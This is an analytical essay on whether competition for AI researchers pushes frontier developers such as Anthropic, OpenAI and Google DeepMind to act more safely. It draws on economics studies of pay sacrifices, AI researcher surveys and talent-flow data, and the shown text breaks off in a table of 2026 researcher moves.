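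A researcher's employer therefore has more to fear if she might join a competitor than if she might become a teacher. But she can use the threat of joining a competitor only to demand something the competitor already offers. If one frontier developer lets outsiders test its models, researchers elsewhere can threaten to move there unless their own employers do the same. They can't get a long slowdown this way if no frontier developer is willing to slow down. So even influential researchers would find it easier to spread an existing practice than to win a costly new one.

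The damage to a developer that lost 200 people would also depend on how quickly it could train replacements. If that took a few months, the departures would do little harm. If those who left were the ones who knew how to run its largest projects, it could fall behind its competitors.

There is some evidence that the employees who worry are not the easiest to replace. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more worried they tend to be. According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". This was his impression rather than a count, but he is well placed to hear what his colleagues think.

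Marks also explained that developers carry on regardless because they want the money and believe they are racing against less responsible companies. If the most valuable employees already want to slow down and their companies have kept going, then what employees want is evidently not enough, which weakens the talent argument. Few of them may have tried to make their companies slow down, however. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, urged those who remained not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down.

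Karnofsky's picture of the industry may also be out of date. If the rival chief executives who endorsed Amodei's essay in September 2026 were sincere, more of the industry would like to slow down than he thought a year earlier, and the collective action account fits the industry better. A walkout by everyone who shares these worries would also remove many more people.

### Speeding up the race

Safety-minded researchers who join a safety-minded developer often end up making its models more capable. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, for example, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed the world would be better off if people who understood the dangers of AI were the ones developing it. He researched how to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He resigned about three months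 before publishing the letter in November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Such a recruit speeds up AI if he would otherwise have stayed out of frontier work, but makes little difference to the industry's pace if he would have done the same work at OpenAI. Anthropic has clearly brought many people into the field, since about half its technical staff were new to machine learning. It is much less clear how many of them came because of its reputation for safety.

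Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by building more powerful models and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also thinks it has helped Chinese developers through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. He doesn't estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. But he worked on capabilities and left voluntarily, so his account deserves more weight than the same complaint from a competitor.

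Zarkesh also describes how people who care about safety can come to support going faster. If they think their company is more responsible than its rivals, keeping it ahead seems like a way to protect the world, and it becomes easier to justify giving up a safety policy that might make it fall behind. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and finally came to see faster progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He counts its promise to pause unilaterally, since removed, among the policies it gave up under competitive pressure.

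This is a serious problem for the talent argument, which relies on safety-minded employees to penalize their company for carelessness. If those employees think that winning itself contributes to safety, they may accept a careless decision that helps the company win. The researchers who care most about safety could then be the least likely to leave over such a decision.

Some critics in the AI safety community say the problem began before Anthropic existed. They call its early researchers moderate accelerationists, people who sped up AI while saying that this would make it safer. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. Some also helped write a 2020 paper showing that language models improve reliably with more data, computing power and size. In the critics' view, this work encouraged competitors to build larger models,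 and the founders then used their reputation for safety to recruit engineers for Anthropic, another competitor.

The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. They note that Google's leaders did not treat language models as an emergency until ChatGPT appeared, even though some of their own researchers had wanted to build very large ones earlier. This suggests that progress could have followed a different schedule. But several companies already had the basic technology, and nobody can say with much confidence when one of them would have used it. Much of this work happened before Anthropic could recruit anyone, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's founders than about how the company's reputation affects hiring.

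The founding of Anthropic fits the racing model, since it added a team to the race. If no team knows anyone's capability, and μ and e are both 1, going from four teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%. The new company would make up for this if its presence raised t from 0 to 0.2, meaning that researchers now rewarded every developer with a fifth of what it gives up for safety. That is possible. But the calculation leaves out any increase in enmity between the companies, and the model has no dates, so it can't show whether the new team makes the AI arrive sooner.

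### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported the company's belief that it couldn't lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced models. The argument has some merit, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, which researchers can't study until someone builds them. In June 2026 Anthropic again argued for keeping careful developers at the frontier. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes its warning that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe."

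This is a good argument against closing Anthropic while everyone else continues, but a less convincing one for going as fast as possible. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, a delay of a few years would give people more time to learn how to control it. Olson also asks why everyone would be safer if a sudden leap in AI's abilities happened first at Anthropic, since a careful company might still be unable to control the result.

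Anthropic's position has also changed. Amodei used to say that it didn't matter who won a race to the top. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin recently held a different remark against the company: "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic now believes this, it has a reason to resist any practice that might make it lose first place, even one that would attract good researchers.

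Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering out dangerous biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with more recent sacrifices. The company has admitted outside evaluators, delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of capability researchers into safety work. Moving those researchers answers part of his own objection, because people who joined for safety but ended up making models more powerful can be moved back to safety work.

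Critics of Anthropic can't easily say that safety-minded researchers are powerless and also blame them for accelerating AI. If Anthropic's researchers are easy to replace, their threats to leave would not worry an employer much, but hiring them also hardly speeds up AI, because someone else would soon have done their work. If they are hard to replace, they make a real difference to how fast AI advances, but they also have real power over their employers. For the same reason, Anthropic can't easily claim that its talent forces rivals to behave better but has no effect on the speed of the race.

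Zarkesh now puts more hope in agreements between companies than in having the right company win. He worries that Anthropic's reasons for racing make such agreements harder. The company justifies staying ahead by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, which gives it an incentive to think badly of them. Employees who would be distressed to learn that their work had done harm have the same incentive. In the two-developer example above, competition for researchers made caution worthwhile only for a company that thought its rival was more likely than not to be careful too. A company that recruits people by telling them its rivals are reckless may end up with staff who would never count on a rival to be careful.

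Zarkesh is encouraged that OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, which developers normally guard closely. He sees this as a conciliatory gesture, since companies could use such figures to agree on a pace and check that everyone keeps to it. He admits that the figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its own position. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. But they recognise that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other, and without some way to check, no developer can know whether the others have slowed down.

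## What workers in other fields give up for an employer they approve of

The 10% pay cut in the break-even example was a guess. Economists have tried to measure such pay cuts among biologists, online freelancers, Brazilian job-seekers and male workers across Sweden's private sector. Most found that people accept less pay from an employer whose conduct they like, but the estimates range from under 2% to 44% of pay. They vary partly because workers differ and partly because the sacrifice is hard to measure.

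### Why comparing salaries misleads

Comparing pay at responsible and irresponsible employers can hide what workers give up to work for the responsible ones, because able workers tend to get both higher pay and better employers. Suppose a brilliant researcher turns down $1 million from a careless developer and accepts $900,000 from a careful one. The careless developer then hires someone weaker for $500,000. The careful developer now pays $400,000 more than its rival, so good conduct and high pay appear to go together, even though the brilliant researcher gave up $100,000.

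A responsible company may also offer shorter hours or better career prospects, and its staff may accept lower pay for those reasons.

Even a perfect comparison of pay wouldn't show how strongly workers feel, because a small pay gap can hide strong preferences. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives the example of drinks in the break room. If men prefer coffee, women prefer tea, and the two cost the employer the same, the preference won't contribute to any difference in pay. Similarly, if there were enough careful employers for everyone who wanted one, nobody would have to take a pay cut to join them.

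Researchers can also ask people directly what they would give up. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs, such as writing advertisements for a cigarette brand or for the American Cancer Society. Most wanted much more money to take the less admirable job. But none of them had to turn down a real salary, and such answers depend on how the question is asked. In one survey, job-seekers who named their own minimum salary would give up 12.2% of their wage for health insurance, while those who had to accept or reject particular offers would give up only 7.2%.

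People sometimes take jobs that pay less than the minimum they say they would accept. Many unemployed people surveyed in New Jersey in 2009 later did so. The economists who studied them concluded that those jobs must have had other attractions, although some people may have overstated their minimum.

### Several offers to the same scientist

To control for ability, Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that each scientist received before accepting one. A scientist's ability is the same across all her offers, so differences in pay between them can't come from differences in talent.

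Stern studied how much pay scientists give up to work for a company that lets them publish and take part in the wider scientific community. He expected two opposing effects. If scientists enjoy that freedom, they should accept lower pay. But a company that takes part in open science may also learn early of discoveries it can sell, and may share the extra profit with its staff through higher pay.

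The first effect was stronger. When Stern compared offers to the same biologist, the more open employers offered less. He needed that comparison to see the discount, because the more open employers also attracted better scientists, who are paid more.

Of the classic studies, Stern's is the closest to the market for AI researchers, since it concerns highly trained people with several employers to choose from. But publishing also helps a scientist's career, so she may later earn back the pay she gave up. The result therefore shows that researchers will accept lower pay for the way an employer works, which is weaker than showing that they will accept it for the employer's ethics. Later research also found that science PhDs varied a lot in how much extra pay they would want in exchange for not publishing.

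AI researchers often hold offers from several developers at once. A record of those offers and which ones the researchers accepted would be an excellent test of the talent argument.

### Experiments with job-seekers

An experimenter can also avoid the problem by choosing at random who hears about an employer's good conduct. The people who hear about it should then be as able, on average, as those who don't.

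For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs in two online job markets, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and observed how much pay they would accept. In the first experiment, the message lowered the average demand only slightly, but the best performers gave up the premium they would otherwise have asked for over other workers. In the second, people who had learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job than those who had not.

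The result for the best performers is encouraging for the talent argument, which depends on a few outstanding people. But one of the two markets was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do quick tasks for pennies, according to Columbia Business School, and such small sums are easy to give up. These workers also knew very little about the employer, so one message could change their whole impression of it. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic has usually heard a great deal about both.

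Columbia also suggests a more selfish motive. Workers may think a socially responsible company is more likely to treat them well, and accept less pay in return for that peace of mind. A careful AI developer could benefit from the same assumption, but would lose that benefit if it treated its staff badly.

In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2023) report a larger experiment with ordinary jobs. They worked with Catho, Brazil's largest job platform, and asked 1,206 job-seekers to rate invented job advertisements from 1 to 7. They randomly varied the pay, the benefits and the employer's environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. The job-seekers knew the advertisements were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because Catho used their ratings to send them real vacancies.

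On average, a sign of good ESG practices raised a job's rating as much as extra pay of about 10% of the average wage. This was roughly the same effect as offering a private pension plan, and about 60% of the effect of offering work from home.

Skilled workers valued an employer's ESG practices far more than unskilled workers did, a difference that the average doesn't show. Colonnelli and colleagues built a model in which a worker's chance of choosing an employer depends on the wage multiplied by the value she puts on its ESG practices. Skilled workers valued those practices at 0.150 on a logarithmic scale of wages, equivalent to a 16% higher wage (e^0.150 ≈ 1.16). A responsible employer could therefore pay them 14% less than an ordinary employer and be equally attractive. For unskilled workers the value was 0.014, or little more than 1% of pay.

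The ratings measure interest in jobs that nobody had to accept. Still, the design deals well with the two main problems of salary comparisons, which are that workers differ in ability and that employers differ in more than whether workers approve of them.

### Pay across Sweden

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used real salaries instead. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors of the economy seemed, and compared pay in the top fifth of sectors with pay elsewhere. Their records cover Swedish men in private-sector jobs from 2001 to 2017. They chose men because Sweden's military enlistment tests provided an unusually good measure of their ability, covering reasoning and, through an interview with a psychologist, qualities such as persistence and emotional stability.

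Men in the more sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than men in other sectors who had the same occupation, lived in the same municipality and had similar test scores. When Krueger and colleagues followed men who moved between the two kinds of sector, the gap was about 5%, compared with nearly 10% among men who always stayed in one kind. The stayers may care more about the environment, or they may differ from the movers in some other lasting way.

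Workers in the sustainable sectors did not seem to get better prospects or shorter hours in return for lower pay. The pay gap was about as large at age 55 as at 30, and a separate labour survey showed no sign that they worked less. The gap did shrink among men who stayed with one employer, from about 10% at the start to roughly 4% after more than ten years.

Environmental concerns may not explain the whole pay gap. The sectors that people rated as most sustainable include social work, education and health care, while the lowest-rated include oil, mining and car manufacturing. People may accept less to work in a school because they like teaching, and oil companies may have more money to share with their staff. Krueger and colleagues allowed for how socially responsible and well governed each sector seemed, and the gap remained. But ratings from 700 people on the internet are a crude way to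 separate a sector's environmental appeal from other attractions, such as helping children.

The economists also compared companies within the same industry, which is more like a choice between AI developers. Workers at the company with the best environmental rating in its industry earned about 4% less than their peers. When the economists followed the same workers over time, the gap fell to 1.6%. The rating itself, a finer measure, had no clear relation to pay across different companies, but it did have one within the same company or worker over time. These results cover mainly large, listed companies, and workers may not know their employer's rating. Even so, they suggest that people give up much less pay when they can stay in the industry they like.

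### Behaviour after hiring

Employers also care about how people behave once hired. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that online workers were more willing to do extra work after reading about their employer's charitable giving. The effect was strongest among workers who cared most about helping others. Hedblom, Hickman and List advertised data-entry jobs in the United States and found that a socially responsible employer attracted more applicants and more productive ones.

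For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people online for a short transcription task that left room for cheating. They told some of them about the employer's good works, and those workers misbehaved more than the others. They attribute this to *moral licensing*, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad.

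Both sets of results can be true, because people may volunteer for extra work and also cut corners when nobody is looking. If moral licensing affects AI researchers, those who are proud of their employer's safety record might become less strict about its other decisions, which is close to what Zarkesh described at Anthropic. A transcription task is weak evidence about frontier researchers, but an employer shouldn't assume that people who join for ethical reasons will always behave better.

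### The results together

| Study | Workers and method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Cornell students choosing between imagined jobs | Most wanted much more pay for the less admirable job | No real pay at stake |
| Stern, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* | Biologists with several job offers | Lower pay from employers that allow open science | Publishing also helps a career |
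| *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, first experiment | Online workers, random messages | Slightly lower pay demands on average; best performers gave up their usual premium | Very short jobs |
| The same, second experiment | Online workers, random messages | 44% lower bids | Very short jobs |
| Colonnelli and colleagues | 1,206 Brazilian job-seekers, random advertisements | Good practices worth about 10% of pay; 16% to skilled workers, 1% to unskilled | Ratings, not accepted jobs |
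| Krueger and colleagues, between sectors | Swedish men, 2001–2017 | 5% to 10% lower pay in sustainable sectors | Sectors differ in many other ways |
| Krueger and colleagues, within industries | Staff of large Swedish companies | 4% lower pay at the best-rated company; 1.6% for the same workers over time | Workers may not know the ratings |
| Burbano, on extra work | Online workers, random messages | More willing to do extra work | Very short jobs |
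| Hedblom, Hickman and List | American data-entry workers | More applicants, and more productive ones | Routine work |
| List and Momeni, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* | More than 1,500 online workers | More misconduct | One short task |

### Would people on millions give up more?

The evidence is mixed on whether the rich give up a larger share of their pay for an employer they approve of. They might, because a researcher who earns $5 million could lose a fifth of it without changing how she lives. None of these studies looked specifically at people who earn millions.

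The Brazilian experiment supports the idea, since skilled workers valued good practices far more than unskilled ones did. Earlier versions of the Swedish research also support it. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021) reported a larger wage gap for high-skilled workers, and a July 2025 summary of their work, also called *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, reported a larger one for people with high cognitive skills and people in white-collar jobs.

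The July 2026 version suggests the opposite. The gap was about 16% for men near the bottom of the wage distribution (the 5th percentile) and about 3% for men near the top (the 95th). It was also larger for poorer men than for wealthier ones, although that pattern disappeared when the economists followed the same men over time. A man who gives up 3% would have to earn about five times as much as one who gives up 16% to lose the same number of dollars.

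The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the percentiles allow for occupation and skills. The men at the top are roughly those who earn far more than others like them, and some may be in modestly paid occupations. When whole occupations are compared instead, executives in sustainable sectors earned about 12% less than other executives, almost the same gap as for receptionists. For IT specialists, whose work is most like AI research, the gap was about 10%.

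Star AI researchers resemble the men at the 95th percentile, which weakens the talent argument. They earn far more than other people with similar training because several companies badly want to hire them. An employer may therefore have to match rival offers almost in full, however much the researcher likes its conduct.

These studies average over all workers, whether or not they care about what their employer does. Averaged over all researchers in the same way, the saving in the break-even example was 3% of pay, almost exactly the Swedish figure for top earners. If the developer could pay everyone 14% less, as the Brazilian figure for skilled workers implies, it would save about $210 million a year, still less than half the cost of the practice.

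### The environment and AI safety

Most of the better evidence concerns the environment, and it may not apply to other kinds of good conduct, since workers don't reward them all. In Brazil, good environmental practices and a general certificate of good conduct had the strongest effects, while good social or governance practices had no statistically significant effect on average. In Sweden, sectors that people thought socially responsible paid about the same as others, and sectors they thought well governed paid nearly 5% more, probably because well-run companies do better.

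AI safety is partly like environmental protection and partly like corporate governance. Like pollution, a dangerous model could harm people who never bought it. But much of the daily work of safety consists of internal controls, audits and rules about who can approve a release, which resemble governance. A developer that wants to attract researchers might do better to talk about the harm it prevents than about its internal procedures.

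In one way, AI researchers have more reason to care than the people in these studies. A capability researcher builds the technology she may be afraid of, while an accountant at an oil company doesn't drill for oil. If she thinks the technology could kill her family, she has a selfish motive for caution as well as a moral one. Krueger and colleagues cite recent Swiss research by Schneider, Brun and Weber on the higher wages that go with immoral work. This may be a better comparison than a charity donation unrelated to the job.

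Far more people dispute that AI could be catastrophic than dispute that oil is dirty. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated won't give up anything to avoid it, and may regard safety rules as a nuisance. Even ESG practices divide people. *ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025) found that these practices split Brazilian job-seekers more than any other benefit tested. Support was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people. AI researchers are highly educated, so they may be more receptive than most workers, but a developer can't assume they all agree.

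### Whether employers respond

None of these studies shows an employer changing its conduct because of what workers wanted. In the experiments, the researchers decided what the employer did and observed how workers reacted. The Swedish economists knew what companies paid workers but not what the companies spent to become more sustainable, so they can't say whether the lower pay made that spending worthwhile.

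The nearest thing to direct evidence is a survey of 1,067 business owners in Brazil by Colonnelli and colleagues. When asked about the main benefits of ESG practices, 27% mentioned attracting and keeping talent, fewer than mentioned the firm's own values (59%), its reputation (53%) or complying with regulations (40%). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?* (2025) adds that larger firms, and firms with higher pay and better-educated staff, are more likely to invest in such practices. This is the pattern we would expect if firms were competing for skilled workers who care about ESG, but these are also the firms that can most easily afford the investment.

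In Colonnelli and colleagues' model, an employer can gain from adopting practices that skilled workers like, even without saving on pay. When a productive company adopts such practices, more skilled workers join it, and they produce more there than they did elsewhere. Their pay rises relative to unskilled workers' pay, even though they are the ones who would accept less. The employer gains mostly from having more skilled workers, which fits the conclusion from the break-even example that better hires matter more than cheaper ones.

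The Swedish evidence also suggests that a company might avoid changing by paying its staff a little more to put up with a worse reputation. Krueger and colleagues found that pay was 1.5% to 1.9% higher in years when a company attracted new bad publicity about its environmental, social or governance record. The economists regard the result as suggestive, and some of the extra pay may have been bonuses for the additional work of dealing with the trouble.

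## What AI researchers say they want and where they go

The studies of biologists, online workers and Swedish men can only suggest how AI researchers might behave. AI researchers themselves have answered surveys about safety since 2016, and several firms now track where they work. Most respondents want more attention to safety, and Anthropic has taken far more people from its main rivals than it has lost to them. It is much harder to show that researchers' concern for safety explains Anthropic's gains.

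### What researchers tell surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine learning conferences. The team wrote to 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority.

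In a similar survey in 2016, only 47% thought so, but that survey defined safety differently. Its definition covered research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and gave long-term threats to human existence as one example. The 2019 definition covered making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Those qualities make a product better as well as safer, so some of the rise may come from the wording.

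The questions about military work were more closely related to employment. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% on military logistics. Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents of each project what they would do if their own organisation took it up. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to.

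Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked AI professionals in the United States about defence work. They too found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other projects. Researchers evidently distinguish between military projects, so their feelings about weapons are weak evidence of how they would react if, say, their employer cut a month from its safety testing.

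The 31% is close to the share of researchers who cared about safety in the break-even example, but it doesn't confirm that share. It includes both people who would leave and people who would only threaten to, and none of them had to do either. Building weapons also gives researchers a much clearer reason to object than doing slightly less testing than a rival.

The research group AI Impacts has run the longest series of these surveys. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, had replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies. It found that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and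 permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier.

The same researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked what pace of global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. This complicates the talent argument, because a developer that spent more on safety research would please most of these researchers, but one that delayed a model might annoy about as many as it pleased.

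Opinion may have moved since then. The news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This may well be the same poll, with those who would stop added to those who would slow down.

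"Safety" also means different things to different researchers. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named a threat to human existence as their main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, apparently about the same study, calls researchers' concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. A developer's reputation for preventing catastrophes might therefore not impress researchers who worry mainly about deepfakes.

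These surveys are probably least accurate for the researchers with the most bargaining power. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from frontier developers, because those companies publish less and less in the venues it samples from. Respondents to Zhang's survey were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics.

### Worrying about safety and changing jobs

Researchers who want more safety research may want governments to fund it in universities, and have no view about which company they should work for. Others worry a great deal but stay in their jobs. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports what some of them said. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human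 extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight.

Worry about AI keeps one researcher at Google and led another to leave the company that advertises its safety most. It can also lead researchers to resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon did (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative, so the interviews can't show how common each reaction is. But a developer can't assume that a worried researcher would join whichever rival looks safest.

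A better survey would ask researchers to choose between job offers that differ in both pay and safety practice, as the Brazilian experiment did with ESG. Until someone runs one, the best evidence is where researchers choose to work.

### SignalFire's figures

The best-known numbers come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. Its analysis of AI developers covers 2023 and 2024, and its retention figures come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the same ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1.

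According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was very young. If Anthropic hired 200 people in that time (an invented number), it kept only four more of them than it would have at DeepMind's retention rate. It kept 26 more than it would have at OpenAI's rate, which is harder to put down to luck. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, also describes reports that DeepMind barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they left, which would have helped it keep staff.

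SignalFire attributed this to the autonomy Anthropic gives researchers, its flexible work, a career path that doesn't require becoming a manager, and a model that engineers like to use. SignalFire did not credit safety. Nolan added safety to the list, with Leike's move from OpenAI as the example.

### How growth affects the ratio

A company that is hiring fast will gain people from a slower-growing rival even if nobody prefers it. Suppose a small company has 500 engineers and hires 500 more in a year, while a large one has 2,000 and hires 400. A tenth of the engineers at each company look for a new job and choose at random among 2,000 vacancies across the industry. The small company has a quarter of the vacancies, so it gets 50 of the 200 people leaving the large one. The large company has a fifth of the vacancies, so it gets 10 of the 50 people leaving the small one. Five engineers therefore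 move from the large company to the small one for every one who moves the other way.

In general, if nobody has a preference,

ratio = (small company's hires ÷ its staff) ÷ (large company's hires ÷ its staff)

which here is 100% ÷ 20% = 5.

Zeki Data, a British firm, has rough growth figures for the real companies. It tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's estimates that such staff have grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If we use these as hiring rates, growth alone would produce a ratio of 5.6 to 1 between Anthropic and DeepMind, and 1.6 to 1 between Anthropic and OpenAI.

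So growth might explain a good part of the 11 to 1 ratio, leaving only a factor of about two. It explains much less of the 8 to 1 ratio for OpenAI, where a factor of five remains. The calculation is crude because it combines two firms' data from different periods and leaves out people hired to replace leavers. Including them would narrow the difference in hiring rates and leave more to explain. The calculation also assumes that SignalFire compared the numbers of people who moved. If SignalFire divided those numbers by each company's size, the neutral ratio would be the small company's vacancies divided by the large one's, or only 1.25 in the example.

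The OpenAI ratio is therefore more interesting, though it may involve few people. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists the companies that each developer hires from most. Google and Meta top the lists for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears on the other's list.

SignalFire (2026) does not update the ratios or give new retention rates for AI developers. It instead compares the make-up of their workforces, which SignalFire thinks increasingly resemble those of big technology companies. People still quote the old numbers as if they were current, but those numbers describe a much smaller Anthropic.

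According to more recent data from Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share is surprising because Facebook, as it was then called, came last among the American companies when Zhang and colleagues asked researchers in 2019 which companies they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. Those were different people, and Meta may have changed since, but a poor reputation has not stopped it from hiring almost as many of DeepMind's leavers as Anthropic has.

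Zeki also counted 22 arrivals for each departure at Anthropic in 2025, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Growth inflates this ratio too, but we can correct for it. If Anthropic's staff grew by 152% that year, it lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start (22 × 7 arrivals minus 7 departures is roughly 150). The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. Anthropic's staff do seem to leave less often, perhaps at a third of OpenAI's rate. Part of that difference may be because many of them had only just joined, and few people leave a job in the first months.

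### Meta's offers

Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 gives some evidence of how much money it takes to move a researcher. MacLellan (2025) wrote in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay of at least that much. The largest reported offer was $1.5 billion over at least six years, to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Meta disputed the figure, and as of that August Tulloch had turned the offer down.

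Many others accepted. Meta hired individual researchers and bought start-ups. It also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025. But several of Meta's most prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

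Amodei, Altman and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, all said they would not match such offers. Amodei said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*, and he said his employees were staying anyway. Matching is also expensive, because a company that gives one engineer $100 million to stay will soon face similar demands from her colleagues.

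The researchers who refused $100 million may have expected to make more by staying. The economist Ajay Agrawal, who had talked to some of them, told MacLellan that many were betting on their shares. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $20 million of shares by leaving, and expects them to be worth six times as much in a few years. She does better by refusing $100 million, even if she has no interest in safety. Anthropic encouraged readers to see the refusals as a huge compensating differential, with researchers giving up $100 million to stay at a responsible company. It told MacLellan that its commitment to safety helps it attract and keep talent.

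Agrawal said others cared more about their company's mission and truly believed their work could shape the future of civilisation. That mission need not be safety, though. The best-known refusal was at Thinking Machines, and AMD makes chips.

When Safe Superintelligence was recruiting OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI reportedly offered some of them retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more. We don't know why those researchers wanted to leave. But if they were drawn partly by the new company's emphasis on safety, OpenAI was responding to a demand for safety with money, which is one way competition for researchers can fail to make developers safer.

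### The moves of 2026

In the summer of 2026, six well-known researchers changed employers or announced that they would. Love, Mascarenhas and Metz reported five of the moves, and Axios reported the sixth.

| Researcher | Move | Earlier work | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures | DeepMind had moved most of his old team to other projects; Anthropic was exploring life sciences |
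| Jonas Adler | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | AI coding; proteins with Jumper | Announced shortly after Jumper's move |
| Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Training Gemini, Google's main model; proteins with Jumper | Announced shortly after Jumper's move |
| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | Gemini and AI coding | Said he would work on AI safety |
| Noam Shazeer | Google to OpenAI | Jointly led Gemini | Google had just given computing power from one of his projects to another team |
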